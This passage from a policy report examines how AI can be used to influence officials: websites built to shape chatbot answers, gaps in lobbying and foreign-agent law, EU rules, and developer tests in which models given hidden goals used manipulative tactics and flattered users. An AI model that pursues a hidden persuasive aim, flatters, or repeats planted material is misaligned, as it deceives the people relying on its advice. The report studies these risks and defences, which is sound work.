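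The largest gap in these laws concerns the free chatbot. Nobody at the company contacts the aide who uses it, and a written reply to a specific question isn't a lobbying contact anyway. If the company's lobbyists used the chatbot to support their meetings, its costs could count as lobbying expenses, but nobody would have to tell the aide that its answers were slanted. If the maker were a foreign company, FARA might apply to its American subsidiary. However, the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) exempts political activity that directly furthers a foreign company's genuine business, within limits meant to exclude work for a foreign government. British law doesn't close the gap either, because the UK's separate lobbying register covers only consultants who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants for paying clients.

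For pages planted by a foreign state, the duty to register and label depends on who publishes them. If the state's officials publish them from their own capital, there is no agent in the United States to register. If the state hires an American firm, the firm must register and label the pages. A chatbot's developer has no duty to pass the label on when its model finds one of those pages, because the developer is not acting at the state's request.

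### The Clock Tower X filing

A real American case closely resembles the planted pages. On 18 September 2025 Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign for much of its length, registered his firm Clock Tower X under FARA to work for Israel. Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* (2025) reports that the contract described a campaign against antisemitism, with at least 80% of the content aimed at young audiences and a target of 50 million views a month. The contract also provided for websites and content to produce "GPT framing results on GPT conversations".

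Parscale confirmed that the websites were meant to shape the answers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and stressed that he had done the work openly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*. Under the contract, one measure of his success was "sentiment movement" among the people he reached. Israel paid the initial $6 million through the advertising group Havas. By July 2026 the contract had grown to $46.5 million, according to the Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026). The institute, a think tank that often criticises US support for Israel, found that most of the sites averaged only a few hundred visitors a month, which suggests that people were not their main audience.

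The sites cover questions that officials also have to decide. Within days of the start of the American and Israeli war with Iran in February 2026, they published articles presenting the strikes as a possible liberation, according to Sludge's *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran* (2026). The Intercept (2026) found that the money also went to an AI chatbot company running a mass texting campaign.

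FARA worked as Congress intended in one respect. Parscale had to file the contract, which is how journalists learned about it. Routing the money through Havas did not remove the duty to file, because the Act also covers agents of intermediaries that a foreign government directs or finances. The firm's filed materials carry a label saying it distributes them on behalf of the State of Israel. But the label is at the foot of the web page, so an aide who asks a chatbot about military aid may get the page's argument without it.

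The law covers an agent who "causes" material to be transmitted without a label. A prosecutor could argue that Clock Tower X causes a chatbot to repeat its pages, but the firm does not control what the chatbot leaves out, and no court appears to have ruled on the point. There is no public evidence that any official changed a decision because of these sites.

### What prosecutors enforce

Disclosure laws depend on enforcement, and the United States narrowed its criminal enforcement in February 2025. Pam Bondi, then attorney general, disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and limited criminal charges under FARA to cases resembling "more traditional espionage by foreign government actors", according to the text reproduced on FARA.us. The same limit applied to Section 951, a law against acting for a foreign government without notifying the attorney general. The Justice Department would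 otherwise rely on civil enforcement and guidance.

King & Spalding pointed out in *Trump's DOJ Rolls Back Enforcement of the Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2025) that espionage takes information out of a country, while influence operations put information in. Read literally, the new policy could spare exactly the activities in the three invented cases.

Some prosecutions continued. On 1 May 2026, a Miami jury convicted David Rivera, a former congressman, of failing to register as an agent of Venezuela. According to FARA.us' *Jury Convicts Former Florida Congressman David Rivera of FARA Violations*, he had signed a $50 million contract in 2017 with a subsidiary of Venezuela's state oil company, and prosecutors said he agreed to lobby Congress and the White House. Prosecutors had charged him in 2022, so the verdict is weak evidence of which new cases they would bring.

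The Justice Department warned unregistered foreign agents in September 2026 that it could still prosecute them. The law firm Wiley's *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026) describes the warning as a possible sign of more enforcement after a quiet year. A case announced two months later in the department's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026) looks more like espionage than lobbying. The charges, which are unproven, concern an alleged scheme to watch and gather information on a Silicon Valley technology and defence company.

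In August 2026 the Justice Department said it was considering a final version of changes to FARA's regulations that it had proposed in January 2025. The changes would clarify how to label digital media and widen exemptions that companies and law firms often use, according to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026). Clearer labels might help people who visit a website, but they would not by themselves require a chatbot to repeat the labels.

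Enforcement of ordinary lobbying law is backlogged. The GAO, Congress's audit office, found that most lobbyists who filed reports could document them. But between 2016 and 2025 Congress referred 12,391 cases of missing reports to the Justice Department, and about 54% were still unresolved by December 2025. These figures cover only people who had registered, so they can't show how many lobbyists never did.

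### The EU's rules on manipulation and disclosure

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique aims to materially distort people's behaviour, or does so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

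An AI adviser that invented evidence to make a minister cancel a vaccine programme could meet these conditions. The free policy chatbot probably would not meet them if it only put true facts in a favourable order. The harm requirement is another obstacle, because the Act's introductory text gives damage to health and financial interests as its main examples, and it isn't clear whether a distorted but lawful policy decision would count. The ban does not mention high-stakes decision-makers, although the EU's voluntary code for AI developers does. The Act also does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, where a manipulated decision could do the most damage.

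The Act's disclosure duties began to apply in August 2026. If an AI system interacts directly with people, its developer must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial, with lighter rules for art and satire. AI-written text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest also needs a disclosure, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

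An AI agent that exchanged emails with a member of the European Parliament's staff would therefore have to identify itself as AI. The Act would not require disclosure if a lobbyist drafted an email with a language model and sent it personally. The planted pages could also avoid a label if an editor at the state's hired firm approved them. The chatbot that repeated them would need no further disclosure, because it is obviously a chatbot.

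American law has no general equivalent. A California law that took effect in 2019 bans using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity, but only when the aim is to sell something or influence a vote in an election. It does not cover using a bot to influence a legislator's vote on a bill.

### Laws against impersonating officials

Impostors commit offences whether or not they use AI, but which law applies depends partly on what they want. Pretending to be a US federal official is a crime punishable by up to three years in prison if the impostor acts in that role or uses it to demand or obtain something of value. The people who imitated Susie Wiles and Marco Rubio could face this charge. A separate law covers impostors who pose as foreign officials to defraud someone. It applies only if the official is accredited to the United States, as an ambassador is, so it probably doesn't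 cover the caller who posed as Ukraine's former foreign minister on a Zoom call with Senator Cardin.

A US Federal Trade Commission rule has also banned impersonating government bodies and businesses since April 2024. The rule applies to commerce, so it is more likely to cover a fake official who asks for a money transfer than one who asks about missiles.

Britain's Fraud Act covers lies told to gain money or property, or to cause someone else to lose them. It would not obviously cover an impostor who only wanted to change Andy Burnham's mind about a treaty. The National Security Act, however, makes it an offence to misrepresent one's identity for a foreign power in order to affect how someone carries out public functions, punishable by up to 14 years in prison. This offence fits targeted manipulation of officials more closely than any registration law does. Prosecutors would still have to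 identify the impostor and prove the link to a foreign power.

### Does an AI label reduce a message's effect?

AI disclosure rules are based on the assumption that people will treat a message differently once they know a machine wrote it. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments on policies such as geoengineering and paying college athletes. Some participants saw a label attributing the message to AI, others saw one attributing it to a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved support by about 10 percentage points on average. Most people believed the labels, but the labels did not significantly change how far opinions moved.

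AI labels do affect trust in news. Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that Americans and Britons rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or written by a person. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false. The results may differ from those for arguments because readers can assess the reasons an argument gives, whoever wrote it, but have to take a headline on trust.

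Even a specific warning may not undo a deepfake's influence. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Some of those who had read and believed a warning that the video was fake still relied on the video when judging the person's guilt. An official who learns that a damaging video of a colleague is fake might likewise remain somewhat suspicious of that colleague.

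Labels that identify the source seem more promising. Nassetta and Gross (2020) found that telling viewers a YouTube channel was funded by the Russian government could reduce the effect of its misinformation, but only when the label was prominent enough to notice. *Limits of Lobbying* also suggests that the source matters, since legislators discounted expertise from lobbyists. But in an investment experiment by Greubel and colleagues, telling people that a chatbot came from their bank made no detectable difference, perhaps because the bank's interest was less obvious than a foreign government's.

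None of these experiments tested AI labels on serving officials. Labels may also become less informative as more people use AI to write. If nearly every letter to a minister is written with help from a language model, an AI label won't help the minister tell a pensioner's letter from a foreign ministry's, though knowing who paid for each letter would still be useful.

### Should disclosure go further?

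One way to close the gaps would be to count messages or spending as well as working hours. An AI agent's emails would then count towards the lobbying threshold even if a consultant spent only five hours supervising it. Another would be to include campaigns that get the public to write to officials. Federal law does not treat asking people to write as a lobbying contact, but some states' lobbying laws cover it. In Hawaii, for example, lobbying includes asking people to contact legislators or state officials about a bill or an administrative rule (Hawaii State Ethics Commission, *Lobbyist Registration & Expenditure Reporting*, 2026).

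The main objection in the United States is that the First Amendment protects free speech and the right to petition the government, and courts have protected some anonymous political speech. People who fear their employer or their neighbours may stay silent if they have to register before writing to a senator. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule requiring charities to give the state their major donors' names, because it required far more disclosure than the state needed.

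The Supreme Court has accepted disclosure requirements for paid lobbyists. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), it read an earlier lobbying law narrowly and upheld it, but the law still covered pressure on Congress through what the Court called an "artificially stimulated letter campaign". In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), it also upheld the labels in the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which at the time described some films as "political propaganda". These rulings suggest that Congress could require a firm to disclose who paid for a mass of AI-written letters. A disclosure duty on every citizen who used a chatbot to write a letter would be much harder to defend.

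Vague laws also let governments choose whom to target. Covington's *FARA* (2026) warns that, read literally, the Act could require registration for some routine work by charities, universities, think tanks and media organisations. In September 2025, a presidential memorandum on domestic terrorism told investigators to look for FARA violations by non-governmental organisations. That same year, the Justice Department was limiting most criminal FARA cases to conduct resembling espionage. A broader law would give officials more discretion, and some governments abroad have used foreign-agent laws to harass critics.

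A recent case shows why activists worry. A jury acquitted leaders of the African People's Socialist Party of acting as Russian agents but convicted them of conspiring to do so. They received three years' probation and 300 hours of community service, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in August 2026. The Militant's *US court upholds ‘Foreign Agents Registration’ law conviction* (2026), an article in a socialist weekly that opposed the prosecution, calls the ruling a blow to constitutional rights. The article describes the case as a FARA prosecution, but prosecutors relied on Section 951.

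Covert operators won't register, but prosecutors can charge them for failing to do so without showing that they changed a decision. In Rivera's case, the jury had to decide whether he had secretly agreed to work for Venezuela, which contracts and payments could help prove. It did not have to decide the much harder question of whether he had influenced any official.

The best case is for a narrow extension that puts the duty on people who pay for AI systems to contact officials or to shape the policy answers officials receive. A spending threshold would exempt individuals and small groups. For an aide using the free policy chatbot, a notice disclosing its maker's interest in the subject would be more useful than a reminder that the chatbot is AI. Legislators would have to define "policy answers" carefully, since a customer-service chatbot might also explain a law that affects the company's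 business.

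## What do AI developers test for and restrict?

Disclosure laws mostly apply once someone has set out to influence an official. AI developers can act earlier by testing a model before release and training it to refuse some requests. They can also close the accounts of people who misuse it. Much of this work is voluntary, but a regulator now asks developers about it if their models are available in the EU.

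### The EU's code for developers

Makers of general-purpose AI can use the *Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models and specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". The definition of harmful manipulation stresses long exchanges and influence that people cannot reasonably detect, so it fits a slanted AI adviser well.

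A company that signs the safety chapter must consider all four risks. For manipulation, it has to write scenarios of how the harm could happen, test the model, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. It then compares the result with limits it has set and releases the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. It must send the EU's AI Office a report before the release. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one already judged safe or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

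The *Code of Practice* does not define "high-stakes decision-maker", so a company could test its model on members of the public and argue that the results also apply to ministers. The European Partnership for Democracy also finds the wording on manipulation too vague, but most of the changes it proposes concern elections.

Signatories must report serious incidents within two to 15 days of learning that their model was involved, depending on the harm. The deadlines cover disrupted infrastructure, cybersecurity breaches, deaths, and serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. A distorted but lawful decision might not count as a serious incident, just as it might not fall under the AI Act's ban on manipulation, and the developer would probably never hear about it.

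*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI, whose changes to Grok's political answers are the best documented of any developer's, signed only the safety chapter, the one that covers manipulation. Euronews (2025) reports that Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code would hold back innovation. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act and show their compliance in some other way.

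### Enforcement so far

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Models released before August 2025 have another year to comply (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff.

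On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked makers of the most advanced models extra questions about their systemic-risk duties. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and followed a series of security incidents at leading AI companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Manipulation was therefore probably not the most urgent subject.

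The companies that signed the code also meet in a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. At its third meeting, in March 2026, members discussed how to define realistic manipulation scenarios that could guide testing. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* gives chatbots, applications and widely distributed AI-generated content as examples. These examples describe channels without specifying who is targeted. A chatbot scenario could involve a lonely teenager or a finance minister, and companies that tested only scenarios with teenagers would learn little about the manipulation of ministers.

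In July the taskforce's members discussed supplementing pre-release tests with information about how people actually use models, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. They also discussed clauses that let a company change its safety approach if a competitor releases a more capable and possibly unsafe model. The AI Office said companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances.

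### How Google DeepMind measures manipulation

Google DeepMind has published a more detailed test of AI manipulation than any other leading developer. In September 2025 it added a manipulation threshold to the framework it uses to manage severe risks. A model would reach the threshold if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google DeepMind (2026) calls the threshold exploratory.

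Akbulut and colleagues describe the test and apply it to Gemini 3 Pro. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, covering public policy, investment and health. In the policy studies, participants first rated their support for a proposal from 0 to 100. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three groups:

- One group talked to a model that had a hidden goal, to win them over to one side, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.
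- Another talked to a model with the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. Its instructions told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.
- The control group read cards with arguments for one side.

Each conversation lasted at least five exchanges. Participants then rated the proposal again. The researchers asked them whether they would sign a petition that matched their final view, and whether they would donate part of a bonus of about $3 to a group that shared it. Neither the petition nor the group was real, and the researchers explained this afterwards.

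The study separately measures how often a model manipulates (propensity) and how well its persuasion works (efficacy). To measure propensity, the researchers had another language model check every reply in the policy studies for eight tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. To measure efficacy, they compared how often people in each group changed their views or agreed to act.

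The model used at least one of the tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. If replies were independent, a five-reply conversation in which the model had only a hidden goal would contain at least one tactic 37% of the time. The true figure may be lower, because the tactics probably cluster in certain conversations.

More manipulation did not reliably produce more persuasion. On public policy, both versions of the model changed opinions and won petition support more often than the cards did, with no significant difference between them. Neither version had a detectable effect on donations. The model was most effective on investment, where it also got people to stake more of their own bonus. It was least effective on health, where the version with only a hidden goal was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing views.

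Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change of opinion, and disparaging other groups with more. These correlations don't show causation, since the model may have used guilt when someone was already resisting. But the policy results suggest that training a model to avoid obvious manipulative tactics might not make it much less useful to someone with a hidden aim. For example, someone who wanted a minister's AI adviser to favour one bidder for a contract could have it make polite arguments for that bidder.

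The test has other limits as a guide to the risk for officials. Its measure of efficacy counts everyone who changed their mind, including people persuaded by fair arguments. Akbulut and colleagues studied only text conversations in which the model itself does the persuading. They did not test how well it could help a lobbyist prepare for a meeting or an impostor imitate an ally's writing style. Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so even a good test's results for one population may not hold for another.

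Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro concluded in November 2025 that the model had not reached the manipulation threshold. Google both set that threshold and judged the result. The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* still lists harmful manipulation, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk makes the broader criticism that this version still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

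### OpenAI and Anthropic

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have taken different approaches to manipulation in their frameworks for severe risks and in the system cards they publish with new models.

| Developer | Manipulation or persuasion in its risk framework | What its published tests have covered |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Threshold since September 2025 | How often a model manipulates, and how far people change their views and actions |
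| OpenAI | Tracked from December 2023 until April 2025 | Persuasiveness until early 2025; sycophancy and deception in GPT-5's system card |
| Anthropic | No threshold in its October 2024 policy | Persuasiveness of written arguments in 2024; hidden goals, sycophancy and attempts to manipulate users in Claude 4's system card |

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework rated each model's persuasiveness from low to critical. A "high" model would be as persuasive as a politician who could change opinion across a country, and a "critical" one could get almost anyone to act against their own interest. In one test, a model tried to talk another model into handing over money. In another, OpenAI compared a model's arguments with arguments people had written on a Reddit forum. OpenAI rated o1, which it released in 2024, as a medium risk.

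In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework. The revised version tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its instructions for how models should behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

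Critics told Fortune that this was a mistake. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had founded a group that detects political deepfakes, said language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who studies technology and journalism, said the danger depends on the target, giving children and people who know little about AI as examples. But another safety researcher, who asked not to be named, thought it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through OpenAI's terms of service.

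Most persuasion looks minor under OpenAI's definition of severity, because a misled voter or customer does limited damage. But a leader tricked into starting a war could easily cause harm on the scale OpenAI describes, although many other people would have to go along with the decision. OpenAI's requirement that risks be measurable is a better reason for dropping the persuasion category, since neither of its tests showed what a model could do to a head of government.

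OpenAI has since had to revisit parts of the problem. Ten days after publishing the new framework, it released an update to GPT-4o, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users too heavily. OpenAI admitted that its pre-release checks had not specifically measured sycophancy, and it later reported such tests for GPT-5. It also signed the EU code, which committed it to assessing its most advanced models in the EU for harmful manipulation, though signing did not restore persuasion to OpenAI's own framework.

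In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but said the subject was not yet understood well enough for a commitment. Earlier that year, it had found that arguments written by Claude 3 Opus were about as persuasive as those written by people. Its later tests measure whether a model tends to try to manipulate users, not whether users would give in. As a signatory of the EU code, Anthropic has the same duty as OpenAI to assess manipulation.

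The companies' usage rules also differ. OpenAI's rules of October 2025 ban lobbying, deceit and impersonation. In September 2025, Anthropic narrowed its broad ban on lobbying and campaign content to uses that are deceptive, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. Google bans impersonation meant to deceive. A ban on impersonation is fairly easy to apply when a user explicitly asks to impersonate a president's chief of staff, but a ban on lobbying is much harder to apply because a request for a two-page brief on pension reform looks the same whether it comes from a lobbyist, a student or a minister's aide.

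OpenAI's investigations found the accounts behind Nimbus Hub Consulting, the supposed Hong Kong firm that courted American officials. But developers' rules and investigations cannot stop someone who runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own computers.

### The test nobody has published

None of these companies has published a test of whether a model can sway, over several weeks, one well-informed person who can consult staff and rival sources. Akbulut and colleagues came closer than most to real decisions by asking participants for money and signatures. But they barred policy participants from leaving the browser window so that nobody could look up the invented organisations, a check that a minister's staff would make first. The academics' eight-week experiment on covert persuasion lasted long enough, but its participants were members of the public with no staff and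 no decision to make.

Few senior officials could spare the time for such a test, and fewer would agree to let a company deceive them about real decisions. Akbulut and colleagues say that researchers can't ethically cause real harm to participants, so they couldn't run a faithful test of harmful manipulation on a working minister. Developers also have little time for testing before a release. The *Code of Practice* suggests that at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, and an eight-week test would take twice that minimum, not counting analysis.

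Developers could simulate the minister with another language model, which would be quick and harmless. But in the Gemini study, the model used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than with real ones, probably because the simulated participants behaved differently in conversation. Testers could use a simulated minister to find arguments worth trying on people, but not to learn how a real minister would respond.

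A more workable substitute would be a two- or three-week exercise with former officials. Each team would have a decision-maker and two or three aides, and govern an invented country with the help of an AI adviser. Researchers would give some teams a neutral adviser and others one secretly instructed to promote a particular option on certain decisions. They could also remove the aides from some teams, or give some teams briefings from a rival source. Participants would consent beforehand to the possibility that their adviser was slanted. That would make them more suspicious than usual, but officials ought to be somewhat suspicious anyway.

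Researchers would mainly measure how much more often teams with the slanted adviser chose the promoted option. They would also record who, if anyone, noticed the slant. Comparing teams with and without aides would show whether aides catch a slanted adviser or merely pass on its advice.

Even this exercise would detect only large effects. Suppose 40 teams each make six decisions, giving 240 in all. Decisions by the same team tend to resemble each other, which reduces what each adds:

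*effective number of decisions = total decisions ÷ (1 + (decisions per team − 1) × correlation within a team)*

With a correlation of 0.3, the 240 decisions provide about as much information as 96 independent ones, or 48 for each kind of adviser. That is enough to reliably detect a rise from 30% to 58% in how often teams choose the promoted option, but not a rise from 30% to 40%. The smaller rise would still be valuable to a lobbyist before a close vote. Several developers could detect it by pooling their results if they used the same scenarios, and the Signatory Taskforce is already discussing which scenarios to use.

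## How can a leadership team protect its judgement?

A cabinet can control how it turns advice into a decision, even though it can't learn from a developer's tests whether a particular piece of advice was slanted. Some of the most useful procedures are decades older than chatbots. They suit this problem because a team can follow them without knowing who is trying to manipulate it, or how.

### Decision hygiene

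*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, recommends "decision hygiene", routine procedures that reduce error in judgement without knowing in advance which error will occur. Sibony explains in Inquirer's *Why group discussions often make decisions worse* that the name refers to prevention, as with handwashing. The errors include bias, where judgements err in the same direction, and noise, where judgements of the same case vary. Teaching people about these errors does not seem to be enough. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony report in *Before You Make That Big Decision…* that, in their experience, awareness of biases has done little to improve business decisions.

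Under these procedures, each team member writes down an estimate before any discussion. The team splits the decision into a handful of questions and scores each one using only the evidence on that question. Nobody gives an overall verdict until all the scores are in. If the answer is a number, the team averages its members' independent estimates.

The best evidence is for scoring each factor separately and delaying the overall verdict, and it comes from hiring. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, recounts how Kahneman changed the Israeli army's interviews in 1956. Interviewers had been giving each recruit a single overall rating, which predicted later performance poorly. He had them score six traits instead, such as punctuality and sociability, and a simple average of the scores predicted better. Interviewers' intuitive judgements were also useful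 if they made them after scoring the traits, and combining those judgements with the average worked best. Dozens of later studies have favoured structured interviews.

There is much less evidence from boardrooms. The article's main example is an unnamed venture capital firm whose members said the method saved time and led to several better investments. The method's designers, who wrote the article, admit that measuring its effects will take years. They think it adds little work to a board's decision, because staff only have to end each chapter of their report with a rating and the board discusses the chapters in order.

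Writing estimates down first helps keep people from influencing each other. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites research in which just seeing other people's forecasts made a crowd's forecasts more alike and could make their average less accurate. Writing an estimate down takes each person a few minutes.

### Structured analysis and organised dissent

Intelligence agencies teach more elaborate methods, known as structured analytic techniques. One of the best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which analysts list every plausible explanation and mark which evidence counts against each. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) compared analysts who had just learned this technique with colleagues who used no set method. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their probability estimates were slightly less accurate. The researchers then adjusted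 all the analysts' estimates so that each person's probabilities added up to 100%, and averaged them across people, which cut the average error by 61%.

The evidence on assigned devil's advocates is also mixed. In an experiment by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth, participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case. Some faced a dissenter who really disagreed with them, and others faced one whom the experimenter had asked to disagree. Both made identical arguments, according to Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018), but the assigned dissenter mostly prompted people to think of more support for what they already believed. A follow-up study, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), measured the solutions people produced, and real dissent again worked better than any version of the devil's advocate role.

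An assigned devil's advocate may still be better than none. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*. Some groups had a devil's advocate, and others used dialectical inquiry, which sets two opposing plans against each other. Groups with a devil's advocate based their plans on better assumptions but took longer to finish.

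A red team, which attacks a plan on the leader's behalf, applies the same idea on a larger scale. In McKinsey's *Four ways to assess projects and keep them on track*, Tim Koller suggests having teams from different parts of a company argue opposite sides of an important decision before the board. This is practitioners' advice, not a test result, and preparing two full cases could take staff days or weeks. If someone on the leadership team already disagrees, asking them to write the opposing case can save that time.

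### Procedures for consulting an AI

Leaders can apply the first rule of decision hygiene to AI by writing down their own view before reading the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two other ways of making people think in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them.

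| Share who identified the right ingredient | All questions | Questions the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| AI suggestion with one of the three forcing designs | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs prevented some of the damage, but people using them still did much worse than people who had no AI. Answering first was not detectably better than waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. A team worried about manipulation should care most about the last column, because a slanted AI adviser will be wrong on the points that someone wants to influence.

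Other experiments show how strongly AI advice influences people who have already committed to an answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made estimates from tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimates. In their final estimates, they gave a weight of 0.55 to their own figure and 0.44 to the AI's, so they moved almost halfway, whether or not this made them more accurate. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people who had recorded a forecast gave a weight of 0.55 to advice from either a personal AI or a human expert, and 0.65 to advice from a company's AI. When they heard from both AIs, they gave their own forecast a weight of only 0.35.

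Writing a view down first leaves a record of how far the AI moved each person, though it does not stop the AI's influence. It may also make people cling to a bad first guess. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) treats this as an open question. It proposes software that hides the AI's answer until the user has recorded an estimate, the evidence for it and a confidence level. The form people use to record their views should also let them say that they don't know. In an experiment reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice made people less willing to withhold judgement and cut their accuracy by 18 percentage points.

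The evidence for questions that force reflection is weaker. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. People who first had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts than people who had to imagine changing one of its steps. But they did not do detectably better than people who got no questions, and the ranking on accuracy reversed when the researchers adjusted for differences between participants. A leadership team has little reason yet to spend time on such questions.

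AI models tend to agree with their users, so the wording of a question can affect the answer. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes research in which opinions stated in the first person swayed models more than the same opinions in the third person. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) reports a finding by Dubois and colleagues that models flatter more when users state a view than when they ask a question, and more still when users sound convinced. A minister should therefore ask "What are the main effects of selling the port?" rather than "I'm sure we should sell the port, aren't I right?" Telling the model not to flatter is less reliable, because *SWAY* (2026) found that this can make the problem worse.

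A team can take a few more minutes to ask an AI for the opposing case. People who play devil's advocate may argue half-heartedly or become unpopular, according to research cited in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), and using an AI can avoid some of these drawbacks. The paper also describes an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which an AI devil's advocate improved groups' predictions of risk under some conditions. But Nemeth's results give reason to doubt that an AI playing this role can replace a colleague who sincerely disagrees. A model with a hidden aim could also make the opposing case deliberately weak, so the team should ask a different model or, better, a person.

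Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave an AI a more limited job. They asked 138 online groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some information the others lacked, and it pointed each of them to a different candidate. In some groups, an AI summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and raised alternatives when a consensus seemed to be forming. It was not given the right answer. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of groups with the AI, compared with 32.6% of groups without it.

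Groups with the AI were also much more likely to vote unanimously, and only unanimous votes counted, so part of the improvement may have come from agreement rather than insight. The comparison groups had no facilitator, so a good human chair might have helped as much. Still, an AI facilitator has less opportunity to push a particular option if it isn't given facts about the options.

Finally, staff should attach the prompt, the model's name and version, and the date to any AI answer they pass on. This takes a minute and lets a minister see whether the question had already ruled out some options. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) recorded these details automatically for thousands of football forecasts, but nobody seems to have tested whether doing so improves decisions. Checking important claims against the original document takes longer but has some experimental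 support. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who used the source document were slower than people who used an AI-made aid, but much better at spotting wrong answers.

### Why five models may not give five opinions

A cautious team might consult several AI models and average their answers. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose *n* advisers each have errors with variance *s*², and the errors of any two have correlation *r*. The variance of their sum is *ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of their average:

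*variance of the average = s² × (r + (1 − r) ÷ n)*

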